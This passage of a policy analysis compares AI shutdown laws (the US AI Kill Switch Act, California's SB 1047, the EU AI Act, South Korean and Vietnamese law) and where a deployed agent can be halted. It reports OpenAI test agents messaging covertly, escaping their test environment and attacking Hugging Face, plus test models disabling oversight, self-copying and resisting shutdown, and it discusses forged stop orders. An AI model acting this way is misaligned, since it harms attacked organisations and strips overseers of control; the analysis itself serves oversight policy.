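Before issuing an order, the secretary must consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company must carry out the order "as soon as practicable" and preserve the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic records of what the system did. It must also warn operators and users, as far as it can, how the order may affect them, and confirm to the secretary that it has complied. Preserving the weights keeps evidence for investigators and makes the shutdown reversible, but it also leaves a dangerous model in storage, where it could be stolen.

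The agency must verify the company's confirmation by audit, telemetry, on-site inspection or other forensic work. This is an improvement on June, when there was no known outside check on Anthropic's compliance. The secretary must also report to Congress on the incident, the order and the reasons for the order, but the bill sets no deadline.

So the secretary can order a shutdown, but only the company can carry it out, because each company builds and operates its own switch. A company can also use its switch without waiting for an order. If the switch fails, or a model has locked the company's engineers out, the secretary has no one else to order, because the bill gives no role to electricity suppliers, chip makers or cloud companies that only rent out machines. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) adds that the scheme would still rely on the cooperation of profit-driven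 companies.

The penalties are meant to secure that cooperation. After notice and a chance for a hearing, a company could pay up to $2 million a day for lacking a working switch and up to $20 million a day for breaching the emergency provisions. The higher figure comes to $7.3 billion a year. A company earning more than that from a model would lose less money by defying the order than by obeying it, so for the largest developers the more serious threat may be the attorney general, who could ask a court to compel them.

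Under another clause, a breach caused by a "technical defect" does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This weakens the penalties where they matter most, because a switch that jams during an emergency would probably count as a technical defect.

The bill also doesn't require anyone to test the switches beforehand, since the audit comes only after an order. A switch that breaks unnoticed once in ten years on average, as in the earlier example, has a 39% chance of being broken after five years without a test. The agency could require regular drills in its rules, and probably should.

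### What the text leaves out

The version that Lieu's office published, dated ten days before the bill's introduction, has no provisions for delivering an order to a company or verifying that it is genuine. It designates no contact, requires no signature or code, and sets no procedure for calling back. The penalties would help a forger who imitated a letter like the one Anthropic received in June, because a company facing $20 million a day has reason to obey before checking. The phrase "as soon as practicable" presumably leaves time for a telephone call, but in a crisis the person answering may have only minutes to decide.

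The bill also does not require companies to secure the switch against outsiders or their own staff. The timetable makes this worse, because the rules requiring companies to have a switch are due within 90 days, while the agency's voluntary standards for shutting systems down are due within 180. Companies could spend three months building switches before the government publishes any advice.

The Act is just as unclear about how an order ends. An order has no expiry date, and the secretary has no duty to review it or to lift it once the danger has passed. A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails automatically if the secretary does not answer within five days.

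The company can also appeal to the D.C. Circuit within 60 days. That court could presumably suspend the order, but the Pentagon case shows that it may refuse and then take months to rule. Only the company may appeal, so a hospital or bank that loses a system it depends on would have to hope that the developer does.

Lieu's general view of legislation may explain some of these gaps. On 1 December he said that Congress should set broad standards and leave agencies to carry them out, because detailed requirements could need revisiting as the technology changes (Saxena, 2026, *Incoming Caucus Chair Ted Lieu Readies AI Safety Bill, Pushes Kill Switch*). That is a good reason to keep encryption methods out of a statute, but not to omit who may end an order and on what grounds, because those rules will not change with the technology.

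The Pentagon dispute raises a harder problem. The D.C. Circuit has upheld Anthropic's exclusion as a supplier, partly because of the company's continuing influence over its models. The bill would require Anthropic to be able to stop inference, and it contains no exemption for military systems. Anthropic has no means of shutting down the Claude models on the Defense Department's systems. If the duty extends to those copies, the company would have to build the kind of control the department said it feared. If it does not, the secretary's order would not reach the models on the military's network.

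### California's earlier attempt

SB 1047, a California bill of 2024, divided responsibility for shutdowns differently. It too applied to models whose training cost more than $100 million, but it calculated that cost from prices at the start of training and added a minimum amount of computation. Before training such a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", meaning a halt to the training, the model itself and any modified versions under its control. The legislature had limited this requirement to copies under the developer's control after critics pointed out that nobody can recall weights once they are public.

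SB 1047 placed a second duty on companies that operate large computing clusters. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run models.

| | AI Kill Switch Act (2026) | SB 1047 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a stop | The secretary, after an incident; the company at any time | The developer, under conditions it sets out in advance |
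| Who carries it out | The company offering the model | The developer and, for large customers, the cluster operator |
| Does it cover training? | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Who checks | The agency, after each order | An independent auditor, every year |
| Security duty | None | Protection of the model against unauthorised access |

Under SB 1047, a model on a rented cluster would therefore have had two switches, either of which could stop it. If a rogue model had locked out its developer, the cluster operator could still have shut it down. But the second switch would also have given attackers another company to deceive or break into. California's attorney general could have sued a developer and asked a court for an injunction, but no official could have ordered a shutdown directly. The federal bill instead lets a central authority order a shutdown and relies on the developer alone to carry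 it out.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He argued mainly that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller models might be just as dangerous. He did not particularly object to the shutdown duty, and he now wants a kill switch. In 2025, California passed a narrower law on frontier models that contains no shutdown duty.

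### The case for the bill

Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI and supports the act, says in the sponsors' press release that "no law guarantees" that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Another supporter, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, adds that advanced models in controlled tests have tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Those results support requiring developers to build and test switches, but they also give reason to doubt that one switch, kept on the developer's own systems, will be enough.

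*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligent AI, makes a separate argument for a public authority. In one hypothetical case, a developer notices a serious problem in a competitor's system and spends hours or days finding the right person and persuading them to act. In another, a regulator must halt several companies at once but has no infrastructure for doing so. H.R. 9917 would give that regulator the legal power but not the infrastructure, since it has no provisions on delivery. ControlAI wants governments to have their own switches, which goes well beyond the bill.

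Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can stop their agents will win customers in markets where mistakes are costly. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he says. There is some evidence of demand. Bhargava says that companies are already asking AI suppliers for something like a kill switch in their contracts, because they can no longer shut down software that runs elsewhere. If customers can get one by contract, that weakens the need for a mandate a little, although a contract doesn't protect strangers whom a rogue agent attacks.

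Lieu's office also cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. As the office describes it, the poll covered whether to require a switch, while the dispute in Washington is largely about who commands it.

### The objections

In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in the law and national security publication *Lawfare*, Lisa Klaassen and Frazier (2026) complain that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The bill does give the decision to the secretary, but it is much vaguer about what would be shut off and when. It doesn't define "shut down", and loss of control could mean anything from a disobedient chatbot to an escaped agent.

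In the Washington Examiner op-ed, lawyers and technologists describe a rogue AI that has disabled air traffic control and changed the passwords on its own servers, locking out the people trying to stop it. They argue that a kill switch would not solve that problem and call instead for rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. The AI in their scenario would defeat a switch that sits behind those passwords, but not one at the power supply or with a separate cloud operator. The scenario is therefore a stronger argument against relying on a single switch than against having any.

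Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, thinks the debate is premature. He told NBC that AI systems are not yet at the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut ...", as quoted in Giella (2026), *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, and he would mandate monitoring instead. The July breach counts partly against his view, because OpenAI's agents broke into other people's computers without being told to. But it also supports his case for monitoring, because for four days it was not known whose agents they were.

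CyberScoop's article makes the security objection most fully. It calls a mandated kill switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers will look for and defenders will usually fail to protect. It argues that as AI agents spread into banking, power grids and water systems, the law would build a point of failure into each.

The objection overstates the change for models that run on their developer's own servers. Anthropic took two models offline within hours in June without such a law, because whoever runs a server can stop it. An attacker who wants to cause a false stop can already target those controls, and the bill would mostly require companies to maintain them. The objection is much stronger for models that run on a customer's equipment, such as the military's copies of Claude or an agent inside a water utility. The developer may have no remote control over those today, and requiring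 it to create one would give attackers a new way to reach them.

The CyberScoop article's main precedent is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with guaranteed access for the government. In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that users could defeat that access by attaching a bogus access field that the chip accepted but the government could not use. CyberScoop instead says that the flaw let unauthorised parties exploit the access. In a shutdown channel, the equivalent of the failure Blaze found would be a missed stop. Clipper is therefore a warning that people may quietly disable a mandated mechanism, not an example of outsiders seizing one.

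### Salt Typhoon: what happened to another mandated capability

The telephone network offers a better test of the claim. Since 1994 the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act has required American telephone companies to build their networks so that investigators with a court order can intercept calls. In 2024 it emerged that a hacking group linked to the Chinese state, which Microsoft calls Salt Typhoon, had broken into at least nine American telecommunications companies. That November, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency said the intruders had stolen customers' call records, compromised the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information subject to court-ordered surveillance requests. The copied information could reveal whom American investigators were watching.

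The case closely parallels the AI bill in that a law required many private companies to maintain a standing, sensitive capability for the government. A foreign state reached information connected with that capability at several of them. Spreading the capability among separate firms did not keep the attackers out, because the firms used similar equipment with similar weaknesses. American and allied agencies reported in 2025 that the group had relied heavily on publicly known flaws in routers and other network devices. A single flaw could likewise compromise many developers' switches, particularly if most companies adopted the same software for them.

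The mandate made the break-ins more damaging by ensuring there was something valuable to find, but the evidence does not show that it caused them. The hackers could have got in through routers with known flaws even without a wiretap law, and the agencies did not say in their November statement that the group had used the wiretap equipment to listen to calls.

Wiretap systems have technical interfaces that deliver intercepted calls to investigators, but H.R. 9917 requires no such link between the government and the company. An order under the bill is a legal instruction that the company's own staff carry out. Someone who broke into the cybersecurity agency could therefore learn how to forge a convincing order but could not switch off a model from there.

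This is a real protection, but the telephone case shows its limits. The wiretap law also requires a company employee to intervene before any interception begins, and intruders still accessed surveillance information. A switch's security depends on whether it can operate without that employee. If engineers can trigger it remotely with a password, anyone who steals the password can too.

Attackers would also want different things from the two systems. A spy wants to stay in a wiretap system unnoticed for years. The company would notice a false stop at once and can restart the model when it discovers the fraud. That makes the switch less attractive to spies and more attractive to someone who needs a few hours of disruption at a chosen moment, such as the start of a military crisis.

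The agency would also become a target, because companies would send it incident reports and, during audits, presumably details of how their switches work. The bill exempts this material from freedom-of-information requests, but that would not protect it from hackers. In January 2024, intruders got into the agency's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which held chemical plants' security plans, though the agency found no evidence that they had copied any.

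Salt Typhoon therefore supports adding a security duty to the bill more than it supports the prediction that hackers will compromise any mandated switch. The bill lacks even a clause like the one in the 1994 law that requires carriers to ensure that only authorised interceptions take place. The Federal Communications Commission decided in January 2025 that this clause obliged carriers to secure their networks against intruders, but reversed that decision in November.

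### Buyers abroad

CyberScoop also questions whether any foreign government would want American AI agents if their makers must keep a remote switch. The State Department was evidently worried about this before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July. According to Politico's *House AI 'kill switch' bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), Reuters reported on 22 July that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to push back on talk of a "kill switch" on American technology.

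The dependence that foreign governments dislike existed before the bill, and the June order had already shown them what Washington could do. The bill might make a shutdown more predictable, because it lists the triggers and provides a right of appeal. But only the American company can appeal, and the secretary does not have to consult or warn an allied government before stopping a model that the ally's hospitals use.

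### Prospects in Congress

In early December 2026 the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November elections and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. Otherwise it lapses and someone must reintroduce it. Lieu would be well placed to do so, because House Democrats elected him caucus chair on 18 November and his party will control both chambers. He also plans to publish a wider bill on AI safety, testing and disclosure before the end of the year, which would set federal standards that states could strengthen.

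The Senate has already blocked a simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to install a means for humans to shut their systems down. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to pass his bill, as Anadolu Agency reported in *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). A single objection defeats such a request, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He called it "crazy" to impose rules on a whole industry in a single day without hearing from the people in it, according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Kennedy said there was "no appetite" among his Republican colleagues for doing anything. Paul's complaint was about procedure, so hearings in the next Congress could address it.

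President Trump may be the larger obstacle. In September he called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" and presented himself as a sufficient guardrail against rogue systems, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) quotes him as saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT". Reuters reported that by early November he was telling reporters he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

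Those remarks were about regulating AI in general, so Trump could oppose rules for AI developers and still want the power to stop a model. Giella reports that before the elections he also promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost Congress, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. If he did sign the bill, a cabinet secretary whom he can dismiss would have the power to give the order.

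## How the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam divide the power to stop

H.R. 9917 would let one cabinet secretary order a shutdown. The European Union, South Korea and Vietnam have already passed laws on stopping AI systems, and all three spread the power more widely.

Perez examined forty instruments for governing AI and found binding provisions for stopping AI systems in only seven. The survey covered national laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies whose main purpose is to govern AI. It left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws that only ban a type of output. A provision counted if it let a public authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required a system's makers to build in a way to stop it. Provisions for cutting off a single user did not count.

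The figure of seven out of forty understates the law's reach, because thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots and about ten more are voluntary standards, pledges or company policies that could not bind anyone. But some of the seven are weak cases. South Korea's 2026 AI law qualifies only because a minister can order a company to cease a violation, which might mean withdrawing its system. That law, two Chinese measures and a California law on labelling AI-made content can interrupt only a service or its use. Only three of the forty have binding provisions for stopping a system in operation: the EU's AI Act, South Korea's older Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization and Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence.

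### A dangerous system under the EU AI Act

Suppose a European water company uses an AI system to control chlorine dosing, and the system starts adding too much. The AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses, along with employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement.

The employee overseeing the system can act first. Article 14(4)(e) says that this person must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The system's maker, which the Act calls the provider, must build this in. The Act does not define a safe state. In this case, pumps that hold their last setting will go on overdosing, while pumps that shut off will leave the water untreated. Neither public authorities nor the people drinking the water have any power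 over the button. The people drinking the water can only complain to a regulator, which must take their complaint "into account".

The water company is the system's deployer. Under Article 26(5), if it has reason to think the system may be dangerous even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use without undue delay. It must also inform the provider or distributor and the national market surveillance authority, which enforces safety rules for products on sale. Perez objects that the provider writes the instructions and that the Act gives the deployer no independent means of finding risks the provider missed. That matters less for chlorine, which a water company tests for anyway, than for a hiring tool that can reject good candidates without anyone noticing. In either case, the suspension covers only one customer, and others keep using the same product until somebody warns them.

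Under the EU AI Act, stopping a system is mainly the provider's job. If a provider has reason to think its system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to inform distributors and, where applicable, deployers. A provider that runs the system on its own servers could disable it for every customer at once. If the software runs at each waterworks, the provider may have to ask the customers to switch it off.

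A company can also legally replace the original maker as the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on the system or substantially modifying it. The original maker may still be running the underlying model, but it then owes the new provider only information, technical access and other help in complying with the Act. Perez points out that the duty to act can move to the party less able to stop the system.

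The national authority comes last and, under Article 79, evaluates the system. If it finds a breach, it orders the company responsible to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority can itself ban or recall the system. Article 82 also lets it demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but is still dangerous. These powers over products on the market extend to running software because the Act defines a recall to include "disabling the use" of a system.

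The authority could set a deadline much shorter than 15 days, but first it has to learn of the danger and evaluate the system. A provider has up to two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report most other serious incidents. If the problem affects more than one country, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* summary.

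Article 93 lets the Commission itself request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The request is binding in effect, because a provider that refuses risks a fine of 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is the closest European equivalent of the American order of 12 June, and it too would rely on the developer to carry it out. If the chlorine system were built on a withdrawn model, it could stop working even if nothing was wrong with the system itself.

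In an emergency, none of these parties can operate another's switch. They must notify one another, and Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which they learn of a danger but not the order in which they act.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

Much of this chain does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start. It postponed those duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amended timetable in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the general starting date, so the public powers began on schedule.

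| Who acts | What the action stops | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Human overseer (Article 14) | The system where the overseer works | 2 December 2027 |
| Deployer (Article 26) | The deployer's own use | 2 December 2027 |
| Provider (Article 20) | The system, for all its customers | 2 December 2027 |
| National authority (Articles 79 and 82) | The system in one country | 2 August 2026 |
| Commission (Article 93) | A general-purpose model across the EU | 2 August 2026 |

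The 2027 date applies to stand-alone systems. For AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

The slowest part of the chain has therefore started before the fastest, and a national authority may not be able to do much with it. The postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The amended Article 111 also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market from the Act unless those systems later undergo significant design changes. Read literally, this exempts a chlorine system sold today from Articles 79 and 82 too. A court might read the exemption more narrowly, as covering only the postponed duties.

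The exemption could last for decades. The law may never require a stop button on a dosing system first sold in November 2027, and its maker can keep selling new units of the same type and model. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also removed machinery from the Act's direct high-risk rules, although machinery is where a stop button is most obviously useful. The Commission must write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028.

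In one respect the Omnibus moved the EU towards a single channel. The Commission's AI Office alone now supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. Exceptions include critical infrastructure and regulated products, at least for systems outside those platforms. The office can withdraw or recall a system after notifying the national authorities concerned. A national authority that suspects such a provider of a breach must ask the office to step in, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Companies and governments now know which authority to contact, but a country facing an urgent danger depends on how quickly the office responds.

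### South Korea: any agency can ask

South Korea's provision is much shorter and, as written, much faster. Article 60 of the Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, which dates from June 2020, lets the head of any central government agency request an "emergency shutdown" from anyone who develops or uses the technology or provides services based on it, when necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause to refuse.

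The agency does not have to wait for an incident, as the American secretary would have to under H.R. 9917, or find a breach of the law, as a European authority usually must. Perez counts this trigger as one of only two risk-based ones in the survey that do not depend on the regulated company's judgement. But the threshold is too high to cover a system that was emptying bank accounts.

The same article lets the science minister publish details of what an emergency shutdown should involve and recommend that companies adopt it, but it does not require them to build one. A company could therefore receive a lawful request, have no quick way to carry it out, and presumably cite that as good cause for not complying. South Korea's newer AI Framework Act, which *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) describes as the first general AI law to take full effect anywhere, does not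 require one either. It mentions the emergency shutdown only in a clause funding research into how to implement one, more than five years after the power to request it became law.

Perez doubts that the power could work in a real emergency, because it is spread across the central government without an institution to support it. Two ministries could send a company conflicting requests, or each could assume that the other was acting. The law does not define "central administrative agency", although another article extends the term to agencies under the president and the prime minister.

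### Vietnam: the company and the state

Vietnam's law, in force since 1 March 2026, comes closer to specifying each party's duties. Under Article 12, when a serious incident occurs, developers and providers must promptly fix, temporarily suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record and report the incident and help fix it. State agencies verify the incident and can themselves require a suspension or recall "when necessary".

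In Vietnam, either the state or the provider can decide to stop an AI system, and the state does not have to wait for the provider to fail. Only the provider can carry out the stop. Deployers have no explicit duty to suspend their own use, whereas in Europe they do. A Vietnamese hospital that sees a danger must report it but does not have to switch the system off, even if the provider is slow or abroad.

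Article 12 applies only after a serious incident. Article 35 allows earlier action, but only against systems that were running before the law took effect. Those systems have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, and during that time the state can request their suspension or termination if it determines that they risk causing serious harm. As worded, this preventive power covers only older systems and lapses in 2027, and the state can act against a new system only after it causes a serious incident. This seems odd, and Vietnamese regulators may read the law differently, since the only English text is an unofficial translation.

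### Forged requests and unconfirmed stops

None of the provisions Perez reproduces from these laws requires a stop order to carry a signature or code, or specifies how the recipient should verify the order. An attacker trying to cause a false stop would use a different method in each place.

An attacker has the most people to impersonate under South Korea's law. The attacker can pick whichever agency has the weakest email security, and a message about imminent deaths leaves the company little time to check. In Vietnam, the attacker could pose as the competent agency, or invent an incident and hope that the provider suspends the system before officials verify the report.

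In Europe, a convincing safety warning in the provider's name might be enough to make a deployer suspend a high-risk system, without a forged order, because the deployer must do so once it has "reason to consider" that the system may be dangerous. The duty to act without undue delay would then help the attacker. Only the companies that believed the warning would lose the use of the system, whereas a forged Korean request to a provider could take the system away from all its customers.

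The laws are equally weak on confirming that a system has stopped. Perez found that none of the notification duties in the EU Act requires anyone to do so. The AI Office's new powers are the closest to such a requirement. A company that the office finds in breach must describe the measures it has taken, and the office can inspect the company's premises and order access to its systems. Vietnamese agencies have to verify incidents but not stops, and Article 60 of the Korean law does not address confirmation. Despite its gaps, H.R. 9917 would require the company to confirm a shutdown and the agency to check it.

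### The case for dividing the power

Banks, hospitals and airlines run into AI failures before the model's provider does, as Perez accepts. The overseer at the waterworks can see the chlorine reading and press the button within seconds, without convincing a ministry first. Involving a central authority in that first stop would only delay it.

Dividing authority also keeps a stop proportionate to the problem. In Europe the smallest stop is the quickest, and a wider one needs a decision by the provider or a public authority, so a faulty installation at one company need not affect other companies. The American order in June, by contrast, ended up stopping both models for everyone.

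The European procedure also offers some protection from abuse. Before the AI Office can rule that a company has broken the law, it must send the company its preliminary findings and give it access to the file. The Office must publish its decision, and the Court of Justice can review its fines. Anthropic had none of these protections when the Commerce Department's letter arrived. But the procedure takes time, which an authority may not have if a system is doing harm in many places at once.

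These advantages come from giving each party control over its own part. South Korea's law instead gives every agency head the same full power. Any one of them can decide on a stop, which leads to fewer missed stops but more false ones.

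## Stopping a deployed AI agent at six control points

A Korean agency head can legally order the shutdown of a whole AI system, but the company that receives the order may control only part of that system. An agent's program and the model it relies on usually run on different companies' servers. Perez identifies six control points where someone could halt a running agent, but something survives a halt at each one.

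| Control point | Who usually holds it | What survives a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | Instructions the model has already issued |
| Tool connections | Deployer | The program, which may retry or use another tool |
| The agent program's server | Deployer or cloud operator | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere |
| The model's servers | Developer | The program, and the requests it has already sent to its tools |
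| The chips | Chip maker or regulator | Chips already sold, since export controls govern buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | Everything the agent has already done elsewhere |

The party that usually holds a control point does not always hold it in a particular deployment. For example, Anthropic controls neither the output of the Claude models on the Pentagon's systems nor the servers they run on.

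A developer can stop a model's output for one customer. Shutting down the model's servers cuts off everyone they serve, and cutting the power also stops unrelated work in the same data centre.

Perez does not present the list as complete or as a sequence for shutting a system down. In July, OpenAI's test agents also depended on the channel they used to communicate with one another, which is not on the list and which an operator could have cut. None of the laws and policies in force that Perez surveyed covers the servers a deployment runs on, the chips or the power supply, and none provides for halting an agent at several points at once.

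### An agent stopped after 600 of 1,000 records

Suppose a company has an agent move 1,000 customer records from an old database to a new one. The agent's program sends the records in batches of 50. For each record, it writes a copy to the new database, deletes the original and emails the customer a new account number. After 600 records, an employee sees that some of the account numbers are wrong and wants to stop the agent, but the program has already sent the next batch.

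If the developer stops the model's output, the agent gets no new instructions, but the 50 records already in transit still reach the new database, leaving 650 customers there and 350 in the old one. The agent's program is still running and has the passwords to both. If its designers set it to switch to a second model when the first stops responding, it may move the remaining records.

If the company cuts the tool connections instead, the result depends on which one it cuts first. Cutting off the new database alone is the most dangerous, because a badly written program could keep deleting originals whose copies never arrived. Cutting off the old database first produces duplicates, which are much easier to repair. Either way, the email connection still works, so customers might receive numbers for accounts that do not exist. The program may also save the records somewhere else, such as in a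 file.

Shutting down the program's server ends these attempts, but it may also erase the program's record of its progress. Cloud services often restart a failed program automatically. If the restarted copy can't tell whether the last batch went through, it may send it again, creating up to 50 duplicates and a second round of emails.

For this company, shutting down the model's servers has the same effect as stopping the model's output, but it also cuts off the model's other users. Disabling the chips would have much the same effect. Cutting the power to the model's data centre would leave the agent's program and the databases running if they are somewhere else. If they are in the same building, the cut could interrupt the writing of a record and damage the log. A database can usually undo a half-finished change when the power returns, but this job spans two databases, and neither has a record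 of whether the other finished.

Stopping the agent at any of the six points would not recall the 600 emails. If the agent had been sending the records to an outsider, the company could restore its own database, but the outsider would still have 600 people's details.

### What a safe state would require

To reach a safe state, the company first has to block new batches while keeping both databases running. It then has to finish or cancel the 50 records in progress and withdraw the program's passwords, so that a restarted copy can do nothing. Next, somebody compares the two databases with a log that the agent could not alter, and sorts the customers into moved, unmoved, duplicated and missing. Until that is done, staff need to be able to search both databases. Otherwise the 350 or 400 people still in the old one will seem not to exist, which would be a serious problem at a pharmacy.

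Only then can the company choose between finishing the move by other means and going back. Going back would be easy if the program had kept every original until somebody had checked the whole move. The company could then abandon the new database and correct only the emails. This precaution costs little and would help the customers more than any choice of switch. But according to Perez, many deployed agents have no such way to undo their work.

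H.R. 9917 would require the developer to preserve its model weights and telemetry, but the company that deployed the agent would usually hold the log of which customers had moved. Neither that bill nor California's SB 1047 specifies the order in which to apply its measures.

A halted system also has to stay halted. In July 2013 an unattended train rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and derailed, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people. Perez points out that the regulators' response dealt with keeping a stopped train in place. Canada's transport department ordered railways to keep unauthorised people out of unattended locomotives and to remove the reverser, the handle that sets the direction of travel. Withdrawing an agent's passwords does a similar job, because if someone restarts the program, deliberately or by accident, it cannot reach anything.

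### How Hugging Face stopped OpenAI's agents

The July intrusion ended at the systems under attack, which are not in Perez's table. Two employees of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later investigated the agents' behaviour. Perez summarises their findings from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another during a test of their hacking abilities, but the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a message board of their own. They left their test environment, and 700 of them joined the several-day attack on Hugging Face.

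Hugging Face said its own AI systems detected and analysed the intrusion, reconstructing more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions in hours instead of days, according to Free Press Journal's *Explained* (2026). By 20 July, Hugging Face had confirmed that an AI agent had powered the attack, Fadilpašić reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'* (2026). OpenAI announced the next day that the agents were its own.

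Hugging Face could act without knowing whose agents they were, because it controlled the systems they were attacking. In Perez's scheme the deployer holds the tool connections, but whoever runs the service at the other end can cut them too. Because the whole shutdown channel was inside Hugging Face, its staff and software could detect the attack, act on it and check that it had ended without sending another organisation an order that someone could forge or delay.

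That stop protected only Hugging Face. The company could not halt the model or the agents' programs, which OpenAI was running. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents also used other organisations' exposed login details. OpenAI could have protected all of these organisations at once by halting the agents.

OpenAI was in a far better position to stop its agents, since it controlled the model, the servers and the test. But in the preceding weeks it missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, as Sabin reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026). The agents had been communicating in unexpected ways since May. Their message board was wiped and then reappeared, according to the section headings of OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI's technical report says that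 the safeguards on its public products would have identified the activity as unsafe. OpenAI had switched some safeguards off for the test to measure the models' full capabilities.

This is good evidence for having a second switch controlled by a different organization. OpenAI had the most control over the agents but failed to stop them, and Hugging Face stopped them with much less. OpenAI concluded that security controls must be independent of one another. Still, Hugging Face could act only after the agents had entered its systems and reached internal credentials. It is also a technology company with its own security team and AI tools, and a small hospital in the same position might not have noticed the intrusion.

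### What stopped other AI systems

Perez took a broader view by coding the AI Incident Database, and found no stop in about 80% of cases. He used the May 2026 version, which contained 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He developed his coding rules on 80 of them, and two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, coded the rest. Perez then dropped 187 incidents in which AI was only incidental to the harm.

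For each incident, the models recorded what had stopped the system and whether a stop had been available, possible but missing, or impossible in principle. Where their answers differed, Perez applied rules he had fixed beforehand, and he decided the hard cases himself.

In the 241 incidents where something did stop the system, the stop came from:

- a private decision, such as a company withdrawing its product (76);
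- a government agency (58);
- a court (41);
- a platform or cloud provider (34);
- a technical cut-off built into the system (32).

The built-in cut-off is the closest to what most people mean by a kill switch, and it was the rarest. The 972 incidents without a stop suggest that more switches would solve only part of the problem. In 340 of them, somebody had a way to stop the system but did not use it. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle but missing. Perez judged that 506 of these lacked the legal authority and 126 the technology.

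For agents the pattern was reversed, with the technology to stop them missing in 30 cases and the authority missing in five. Perez cites this result as one reason to require technical means of stopping AI systems. But 15 of those 30 cases involved vehicles, eight involved robots and only six involved software agents like the one moving customer records. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in controlled tests, but Perez found only two incidents in which a system resisted being stopped.

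The coding has other weaknesses. The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but they would have agreed on roughly 63% by chance because most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect, was 0.46 for what had stopped the system and 0.32 for whether a stop had been feasible. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the models had agreed, and changed his mind about five. Language models trained on much the same text can make the same mistakes, so a second model is a weaker check on the first than it seems.

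Two coding decisions affect the totals. In one, Perez classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as cases where the obstacle is a lack of legal authority, though he accepts that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who thinks the technology is the real obstacle would move many of the 506 cases to the other group.

The definition of a stop is also hard to apply consistently. In 2016 a security robot ran into a small child at a shopping mall in Silicon Valley, and the mall withdrew its robots within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, because the harm was already over. But he does count Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests in 2018, although Uber acted only after one of its cars had killed a pedestrian. A stricter or looser rule would change the 80% figure but would probably still leave a majority of incidents without a stop, since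 Perez says resolving the contested cases the other way would raise the figure to about 86%.

### Impersonated stop orders

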